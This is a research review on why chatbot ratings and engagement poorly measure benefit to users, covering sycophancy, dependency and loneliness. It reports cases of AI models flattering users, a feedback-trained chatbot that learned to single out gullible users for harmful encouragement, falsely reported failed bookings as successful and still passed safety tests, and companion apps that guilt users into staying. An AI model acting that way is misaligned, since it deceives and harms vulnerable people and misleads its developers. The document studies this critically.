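Developers can reduce this kind of flattery. Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical (Stanford, 2026). Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter people who asked about relationships, and trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations based on those situations. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could do this because it looked for flattery directly, whereas users asked which conversations needed fixing might well have pointed to others.

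### Training on simulated users

All this evidence concerns how people rate a chatbot's existing replies, but training on ratings also changes the replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The researchers designed the simulated users so that a chatbot could win their approval in harmful ways, such as encouraging a bad habit.

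Within a few rounds, the chatbot was supporting people's self-destructive impulses, playing down the consequences of risky choices and agreeing with extreme political opinions. It also sometimes told simulated customers that a failed booking had gone through, and they were pleased because they couldn't see the error.

In a more realistic version, only a few of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement, and those few had background information suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them and treat them badly while giving everyone else sensible advice.

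It may seem odd that such a small group could have so much influence. An invented example shows why it can. Suppose that an honest reply pleases 80% of ordinary users but only 30% of vulnerable ones, while an encouraging reply pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, overall approval is as follows:

| The chatbot's behaviour | Overall approval |
|---|---|
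| Honest with everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouraging to everyone | 21.4% |
| Honest with ordinary users, encouraging to vulnerable ones | 80.2% |

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the ordinary majority's preferences would protect vulnerable users, because encouraging everyone would sharply lower its ratings. Once it can tell the two groups apart, ordinary users' preferences no longer affect how it treats vulnerable ones. Its makers would see approval rise by 1.2 points and would probably take this as a small improvement.

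Williams and colleagues found it hard to stop the chatbot from learning to manipulate users. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which might have reassured its developers. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

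The study shows what training on approval can do, but gives little evidence of how often this happens. Real people may not reward these replies as reliably as the simulated users did, and real conversations don't include a note on how gullible the user is. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up for the conversations about risky decisions is unrealistic, but argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour.

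Later evidence makes that assumption more plausible. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary people prefer a model that flatters them, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users give more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that may distort their beliefs. About 2% of the Claude conversations in the December sample showed signs of moderate or severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval in the person's life. A distressed person isn't necessarily gullible, but people disclose their distress in their messages, so a chatbot would have some evidence of who is vulnerable. Potential for disempowerment and signs of actual harm were both more common among more vulnerable users.

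Companies have reported milder effects from training on real users' approval. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often when its developers rewarded replies that got hearts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered people whether or not they were vulnerable. Neither company reported a chatbot that singled out a minority of users for worse treatment, though the table shows that an average approval score could easily hide one.

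### Following advice and feeling better

If ratings are unreliable, looking at what people do might make more sense. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on how to ask for a pay rise has put more trust in it than someone who clicks a rating button. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether people benefit from following such advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

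Researchers recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about mood and wellbeing before the conversation, straight afterwards, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned.

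By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which also received occasional suggestions. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

The researchers combined ten measures, including the PHQ, the GAD and the WHO-5, into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09. After two to three weeks the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. The share of people with a worrying rise in symptoms of depression or anxiety was similar in every condition, at about 6–8%, so there was no sign that the advice had harmed a minority either.

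People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, both by their own account and on the wellbeing score. But people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved at least as much. A likely explanation is that someone with the energy to act on a chatbot's suggestion was already more likely to be improving, or that people who say yes to one survey question tend to say yes to others. Either way, a company can't infer that its advice was good just because the users who followed it are contented.

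Luettgau and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of whether people followed advice was whether they intended to, and that people were more likely to follow surprising advice than predictable advice. Once the researchers accounted for these two factors, people's ratings of how safe, concrete or personally valuable the advice was didn't predict whether they followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them more. This may just be because friendlier people both draw out more flattery and take more advice.

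Twenty minutes is short for a test of whether chatbots help. A doctor's good advice about a sore knee is useful even though it wouldn't usually show up in the patient's general wellbeing three weeks later. The comparison with conversations about hobbies is also demanding, because a pleasant chat can do people good. Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show how either kind compares with doing nothing. It tested one model, from May 2024, with an extra filter to remove harmful replies, on people who mostly weren't in crisis. Participants also reported their own behaviour, so they may have overstated how closely they followed the advice.

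Still, the trial is useful because it measured people later and compared them with others who got something different. When GPT-4o had details about people's circumstances, 77.7% of them followed its advice, compared with 73.6% otherwise. They also scored slightly higher on wellbeing at the follow-up, but did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This fits the pattern in Claude's ratings, because people can see a bad argument while they are deciding what to do, but they can't yet see whether the advice will improve their lives.

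### Where ratings do track quality

Users can judge most chatbot answers more easily than advice about a marriage. About 40% of the Claude conversations in the December sample involved software development, where the potential for disempowerment was close to zero and users can often run the code to see if it works. Claude's thumbs-up rate also rose from 76% to 84% over a year, as one would expect if models were improving and users could tell. Sharma and colleagues suggest that complaints about basic failures may have become rarer as the models became more capable. But software also made up a falling share of the rated conversations, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

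Expert opinion also supports users' judgement in one respect. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), two studies with 210 participants, experts compared AI advice on wellbeing with the most popular human answers on Reddit. They ranked the AI's advice higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice from the same source again. They preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

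Experts who had no attachment to GPT-4o also preferred its advice, even though it did worse on sycophancy. This suggests that the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew it weren't simply addicted to praise, though the experts may have been responding to the same warmth. Like users, they judged only the text, and they didn't find out what happened to anyone who took the advice. Their preference makes it more likely that users are good judges of how advice reads, but it doesn't settle whether they can judge its effects.

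How far a rating can be trusted depends on whether the user can check the reply before rating it, more than on whether the subject is practical or personal. The customer in the simulated travel bookings had a practical request and was delighted at first, but presumably found out at the airport that something was wrong. A programmer may give a thumbs-up to code that works today and leaks her customers' passwords next year. Someone who asks how to word a birthday card to his mother-in-law has a personal request, but he can judge the reply as soon as he reads it.

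### Why a thumbs-down is more informative

A company can usually learn more from a thumbs-down than from a thumbs-up, because users may click thumbs-up without having noticed anything wrong. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's replies are bad and that users rate every reply. They give a thumbs-down to every bad reply they recognise, and to the 5% of good replies whose answers they don't like. They give everything else a thumbs-up.

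| | Users recognise 60% of bad replies | Users recognise 10% of bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a reply with a thumbs-down is bad | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that a reply with a thumbs-up is bad | 10% | 19% |
| Share of replies with a thumbs-up | 84% | 94% |

Before seeing any rating, the company would put the chance of a bad reply at 20%. When users recognise most faults, a thumbs-down raises this to 75%, while a thumbs-up only halves it. When users recognise few faults, a thumbs-up hardly changes the estimate. The chatbot is equally good in both columns, but it looks much better in the one where users miss more of its mistakes. Comparing thumbs-up rates for coding and relationship advice could mislead a company in this way.

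The software blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that thumbs-downs come disproportionately from expert users, who complain about small flaws, and from people furious about a total failure, while replies that are slightly off in tone, or correct but useless, seldom get one. This sounds plausible, although the blog gives no data. Its claim that satisfied users rate replies even less often than dissatisfied ones doesn't fit Claude's data, where about four in five ratings are positive.

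Worse, people also give thumbs-downs to correct answers they don't want to hear. According to tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), most teams that check find that 20–40% of the negative ratings on serious subjects are of this kind. The article cites no source for the figure, which may be little more than an impression. But the mechanism is real. A man who learns from a chatbot that his business plan will lose money may well click thumbs-down, and a company that trains its chatbot to avoid thumbs-downs will teach it to stop telling people such things.

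The blog recommends reading a sample of the lowest-rated replies and sorting them by what went wrong, with the unwelcome but correct ones kept separate. This is sensible and much less work than following users for months. However, the reviewer must be able to tell whether a reply was correct, which is easy for a spreadsheet formula and possible for a business plan. When a reply advises a woman to leave her husband, a reviewer who has read only her side of the story can hardly judge it better than she can.

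## Whether coming back is a sign of benefit

A company could look at whether users return to a chatbot instead of what they say about it. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but people also go back to things they wish they used less.

### More use, for better or worse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been a kindness, even though the empty bowl would have looked the same.

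They turn this into a model of people scrolling through posts or videos, which also fits conversations with a chatbot fairly well. Each person has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever has just appeared, and a reflective side, whose preferences count as what the person really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the value of each exchange to the reflective side while it is still interested.
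- q is the span of that interest, meaning the chance after each exchange that the reflective side wants another.
- p is moreishness, the chance that an exchange makes the impulsive side carry on regardless.
- W is what the same time would be worth if the person spent it on something else.

A session begins with a stretch that the user is glad of. It lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user can't leave until an exchange fails to hook the impulsive side. This second stretch lasts p/(1 − p) exchanges on average and costs W each time, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two stretches together gives:

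average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1. Here are three changes a company might make to its chatbot, with invented numbers:

| | v | q | p | Average length | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| It stays interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| It becomes harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
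| It takes longer to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each change raises the average session from two exchanges to five, but one of them more than doubles the benefit and the other two reduce it. A company that looked only at session length could not tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most-used version of a product is worse for people than another version, it must have one of the same two faults: it is more moreish, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less each time.

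A change that makes a chatbot more moreish can also help the user. A funnier chatbot, for example, may be both harder to put down and more worth talking to, and up to a point the user gains from the combination. But if the company in the example raises p and changes nothing else, the benefit keeps falling, and it reaches zero at p = 0.8, when the average session is six exchanges long. Above 0.8, the user's reflective side decides to stay away altogether. The company sees use climb steadily until the user quits, which may explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

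### Deciding to open the app

In this model, the reflective side decides whether to start a session, and the impulsive side can only prolong one. A return visit therefore shows that the user expects to gain from it, but a long session may not show this. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer retention to conversation length. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) uses a similar idea to recommend content. It assumes that useful content makes users more likely to return in the long run, while content that only appeals to impulse has no lasting effect on whether they return.

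Some evidence from social media supports that assumption. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its safeguards against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

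The length of a test can therefore reverse its result. A test as short as Slingshot's or Meta's would probably have favoured Facebook's clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues also report that changes to ranking rarely affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect, so the platforms mostly don't know whether the users they kept were better off.

Whether people return also depends on what else they could be doing. For the chatbot that is hard to put down, the benefit is 6 − 5W, where W is what the user's time is worth elsewhere. Anyone with a W above 1.2 will stay away, while someone with an empty evening and a W of only 0.5 gains 3.5 and will return. A poor companion chatbot could therefore lose all but its loneliest users.

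The model treats W as fixed, but a companion might change it. Suppose a woman chats every night and neglects her friends until the value of her evenings without the chatbot falls from 1 to 0.5. The benefit of each session rises from 1 to 3.5. She now has more reason to return and, as the model predicts, she'd be worse off that evening if she didn't, but her life has got worse.

People also open apps without reflecting. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model but acknowledge that it may explain much of people's overuse. If impulse can lead people to open an app as well as to keep scrolling, then a return visit, like a long session, could reflect either benefit or impulse.

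### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may enjoy slot machines less every month and still go back to the casino. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same separation in people who talk to chatbots. Their trials tested part of Hannah Rose Kirk's earlier argument that a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a person wants.

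The researchers trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, towards warm, relationship-seeking replies. A multiplier between −1 and +1 sets how much warmer (positive values) or colder (negative values) the vector makes the model. Replies from the warm versions included jokes, expressions of feeling, claims of past experiences and personal confidences, while those from the cold versions were formal and avoided any relationship. In simulations, users could easily get a model to drop a manner set by written instructions, but they had little effect on a strongly steered model.

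Two trials included 3,534 British adults. In the main one, 2,028 people signed up to chat for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with one of five levels of warmth, with or without a memory of earlier conversations, and to either personal topics or debates about UK policy. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

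In the main trial, people who got a warm model differed from those who got a cold one as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

| | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

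All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for helpfulness, so warmth made the chatbot more pleasant but did not make it seem measurably more useful.

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People gradually found the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A company that tested the two for a day would therefore greatly overestimate how much its users would prefer the warm one a month later.

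Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by about two points a week on average, and faster among people with warm models. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so it may partly reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily growing attachment. The greater interest in future AI companionship is harder to explain that way, because the researchers adjusted for what people had said before the trial. In the single-session trial, warmth had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

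The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't rely on what people said about their feelings. At the end they told participants that the chatbot's servers would shut down, and let them say goodbye or finish immediately. The pay was the same either way, but saying goodbye took extra time. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. But people with warm models weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did. Nearly 16% of those felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other levels.

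### Wanting it more while liking it less

Averages can't show whether the same people were both losing interest and growing attached. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each participant, and sorted people into four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. To say how much warmth contributed, they borrow a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

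number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

About 4.3 more people in every hundred had this profile with warm models than with cold ones, or one more for every 23 people. The difference was the same between people who discussed personal topics and those who discussed politics. Discussing personal topics with a warm model was the closest thing in the trial to using a companion chatbot. About 9.1 more people in every hundred had the profile in that group than among people who discussed politics with a cold model, or one more for every 11 people. The trial's odds ratios imply shares of roughly 27% and 18% in these two groups.

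"Harm" is a strong word for this. The profiles depend only on whether each trend went up or down, so a person whose liking fell slightly and who felt a little sadder in the last week could count as showing signs of dependency. About one person in five showed this profile even with a cold, formal chatbot. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative than the 23%, and it suggests that warmth and personal conversation cause more people to show the profile.

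A company can't avoid the problem just by stopping short of extreme warmth. People found the chatbot most engaging at a warmth multiplier of 0.5, where attachment and interest in future companionship also peaked. At the full strength of 1, people liked it less and grew less attached. A developer who adjusted a chatbot's warmth to get the best ratings would therefore end up close to the level that made people most attached. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become warmer, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28.

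Flattery may explain some of that appeal. On a standard test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the warmer chatbots were probably also more agreeable.

### No better and no worse after a month

Warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health, which might have improved if people wanted the warm chatbots because the conversations did them good. Kirk and colleagues scored both by combining answers to questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, given before and after the four weeks. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect on emotional health of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is very small. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm model than to a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

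So the extra wanting came with no extra benefit, but also no measurable harm. The main downside was losing a few minutes a day, which matters more if people would otherwise have spent them with friends.

People who discussed personal matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with participants in the single-session trial, the policy group did slightly better and the personal group about the same. This suggests that talking about one's problems with a chatbot for a month does no harm but takes time that could be better spent on something more cheering. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

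The trials also have limits as evidence about return visits. The researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend, so attendance couldn't show who would have come back unprompted. What people say they want in a survey may also differ from what they later do. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, and only 4% had been using AI for companionship or emotional support every day. Someone who chose a companion and has used it for a year may get much more out of the conversations than these participants did, or be much more dependent on them.

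### Keeping people who are trying to leave

Some companion chatbots make it harder for users to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. For each app, the researchers ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They classed a reply as manipulative if, for example, it tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

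| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its clean record shows that a companion doesn't have to respond this way. The audit doesn't show that anyone designed the other apps to respond this way. A language model trained on many romantic stories may produce clingy farewells without being designed to, and Chai, which had selected replies to prolong conversations, did better than the other four. But a company that selects for longer sessions has no reason to remove such replies.

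De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people from leaving. They had 1,161 people talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
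| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement. The multiple is large because hardly anyone wrote again after the polite farewell. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three or four messages.

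Curiosity kept people in the conversation when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger made people write more in response to all five manipulative replies, but it didn't make them stay longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users were being polite. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include these repeated goodbyes.

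A drop in return visits might reveal the cruder tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 when it said it existed only for the user. When the companion had one more thing to say, the average was 43, no worse than for the neutral farewell, even though participants recognised that reply as more manipulative. If people behave as they predicted, a company tracking retention would detect the problem with possessive companions but miss the "one more thing" reply, which is the tactic that works best.

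### When a companion changes or disappears

People's reactions to losing a companion are further evidence of how strongly they want it. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company withdrew, restricted or altered a companion. Most commonly, in 11 cases, the company completely withdrew a service, a character or a model. Others were less drastic. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play but kept the companion, and Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their conversations.

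For 19 of these cases, the researchers used software to look for signs of distress in about seven million posts and comments on related Reddit forums, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They adjusted for trends on unrelated forums, including one on films and one on mental health. In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect, and the odds of stress rose by about 6%. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 11%, but that estimate is less certain because its plausible range just includes no change.

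When a change took away something people relied on to keep the relationship going, the odds of suicidal language were 46% higher than when the relationship could continue much as before. When the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations or keep using the old model for a while, the odds of language expressing loneliness were 49% higher than when it did. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases.

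These figures come from Reddit posts, and people who post there are probably more attached than most users. The software could also confuse protest with despair, because a man who complains that a company has killed his companion may use some of the same words as someone in despair. Apart from cases where users lost access to their companion, Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked complaints. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often changes cause distress, but they give companies good reason to warn users before a change and help them through it.

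Distress at losing a companion doesn't show whether the companion had been good for people, because it would be expected both if the companion had been a real comfort and if someone had become dependent on it. In this data, stress rose at first and then slowly faded, but two weeks is too short to show how people got on without their companions.

### Telling a friend from a bowl of chips

People also return for years to friends and good tools. Someone may find an old friend less exciting than when they first met, but miss that friend more each time they are apart. On the trial's measures of liking and wanting, this friendship could look like dependency.

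Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that attachment often deepens in healthy relationships as the novelty wears off, but argue that such relationships bring other benefits as they mature. Their participants instead felt less understood by the chatbot each week, and the decline was faster with warm models. This is a reasonable answer for the chatbots they tested, but it may not hold for companions that people choose for themselves, because a friendship is unlikely to develop from talking for ten minutes a day about a topic from a researcher's menu.

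For tools, a decline in liking hardly matters if the tool still does its job. Ratings of helpfulness are more relevant, and in the trial users rated warm and cold models almost equally helpful throughout. If a company made its assistant warmer and more people returned, it would therefore be unwise to conclude that the assistant had become more useful.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a company to find out what kind of product it has. It can ask people how long they want to spend on the product and compare their answers with how long they actually spend. In the example of the hard-to-put-down chatbot, the user wants two exchanges but has five. The company can also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then begins to fall, the product is probably valuable but too hard to stop using, and the company should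 help people stop sooner.

Another method is to interrupt people with a pause or a reminder, which gives them a chance to reflect. Someone who still wants to talk will carry on, while someone who was continuing on impulse will often leave. A plain goodbye from a companion chatbot gives users the same chance. If a company replaced clingy farewells with plain ones, and sessions became shorter but just as many people came back, that would be good evidence that the lost minutes weren't worth much to users.

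The best test would be to take the chatbot away from some people and see how they do. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Researchers could recruit willing companion users, pay a random half of them to stop for two months, and ask both halves about their mood, their friendships and how they spent their evenings. If the companion had been helping them as a good friend would, those who stopped should still be worse off at the end. If using it had mostly been a habit, they might have a bad first week but then feel as good as the others or better.

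The researchers would need to screen out people in crisis and give everyone proper notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI interaction ended, particularly among the most attached. Recruitment would be harder. Researchers could turn the survey by Brynjolfsson's team into an experiment by actually paying some of the people who agree to give up chatbots, but those who refuse even the largest sum may include both the people chatbots help most and the people who most need a break from them.

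## Whether heavy emotional use makes people lonelier

Kirk and colleagues found no measurable change in people's social health after a month of talking to a chatbot for a few minutes each weekday. But some people talk to chatbots far more than that, mostly for emotional support, companionship or intimacy, which researchers call affective use. Several studies have found that heavier users tend to be lonelier. A company that counts these users' long conversations as a success should know whether the chatbot made them lonely or whether they turned to it because they already were.

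### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two papers on the question. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) followed "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT, and compared them with a random sample of voice users. Each power user had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model checked each one for up to 25 emotional cues, such as the user sounding lonely or ChatGPT using a pet name.

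Accounts of the study's size differ. The paper reports over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million automated classifications, about 12 per conversation. Silicon Canals's figure of nearly 40 million interactions probably refers to those classifications. MIT's web page for the study gives over 4 million conversations, but the paper's figure is the best one.

Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority showed most of the cues of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' emotional use stayed level or declined, but a small group's grew. We would learn almost nothing about that group from an average across all of ChatGPT's users.

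The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a survey, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though only a minority of each group did. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode had started out on phones.

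Neither the survey nor the automated checks used a standard loneliness questionnaire. OpenAI also knew little about what was happening in users' lives. If a man's conversations became more emotional, the cause could have been ChatGPT itself or an event such as his father's death.

### What the trial randomised

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report the trial that OpenAI and MIT ran alongside this analysis. They recruited 2,539 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in return for $100. Of these, 981 finished.

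The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text, a reserved, professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the subject of the daily conversation. Some people got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as budgeting, and some could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

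Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the month than at the start, but they also socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less. The heaviest users also became more emotionally dependent on it. But although the trial was randomised, it didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Most participants did little more than the required 140 minutes, while a few chose to do far more, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is a correlation. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't rule out other causes, because a break-up in the second week could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

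The comparisons between versions and subjects ought to be more reliable, because people were assigned to them at random. The March 2025 papers report that, for a given amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, and that personal conversations went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. However, adjusting for use undoes some of the randomisation, because the version people got may have affected how long they talked. The group with the engaging voice and no set subject was the most common among the heaviest tenth of users. If that voice kept lonely people talking longest, then voice users and text users who talked for equally long already differed before the study.

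A later revision of the trial paper reports no significant effects from the chatbot's version or the subject of conversation. It still reports that people who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so randomisation can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

The two studies show that comparing people who chose different ways of using a chatbot can be misleading. On the platform, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text conversations. In the trial, where people couldn't choose, emotional cues were more common with the text version of ChatGPT than with either voice. The gap on the platform probably came largely from who chose to talk aloud and what they wanted to talk about. Phang and colleagues also found that people who were lonelier before the trial had more emotional conversations during it.

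### A year on Character.AI

A month may be too short for a chatbot to change someone's social life. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far chatting was part of people's daily lives, whether people used the chatbots for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They also asked six questions about wellbeing, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging.

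People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who used it intensively at the later date had lower wellbeing. Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year on. The indirect link, through later use, was very small, at −0.03 standard deviations for intensity and −0.02 for both companionship and confiding. A drop of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th.

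Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people in person mainly explains why heavier users had lower wellbeing. They estimate this path by multiplying two links:

(use → time with people) × (time with people → wellbeing) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

But lost in-person time explains only about 30% of the estimated link between intensive use and wellbeing. The rest of the link was −0.06, which wasn't statistically significant, so it could be zero.

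The timing is a bigger problem. The second survey measured later use, time with people and wellbeing together, and the first survey hadn't asked about time with people, so the study can't show that anyone's social life shrank. A woman who stopped seeing her friends because she was depressed, and then spent her evenings on Character.AI, would fit the results just as well as one whose AI companion replaced her friends.

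Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the site where they were recruited. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use. The researchers corrected for such differences, but they couldn't correct for any they didn't measure.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

Other researchers have found that companions make people less lonely. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and measured how lonely they felt before and after, on a scale from 0 to 100:

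| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to an AI companion they took for a human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the one for YouTube. The AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, but those two groups had only 54 and 46 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between them.

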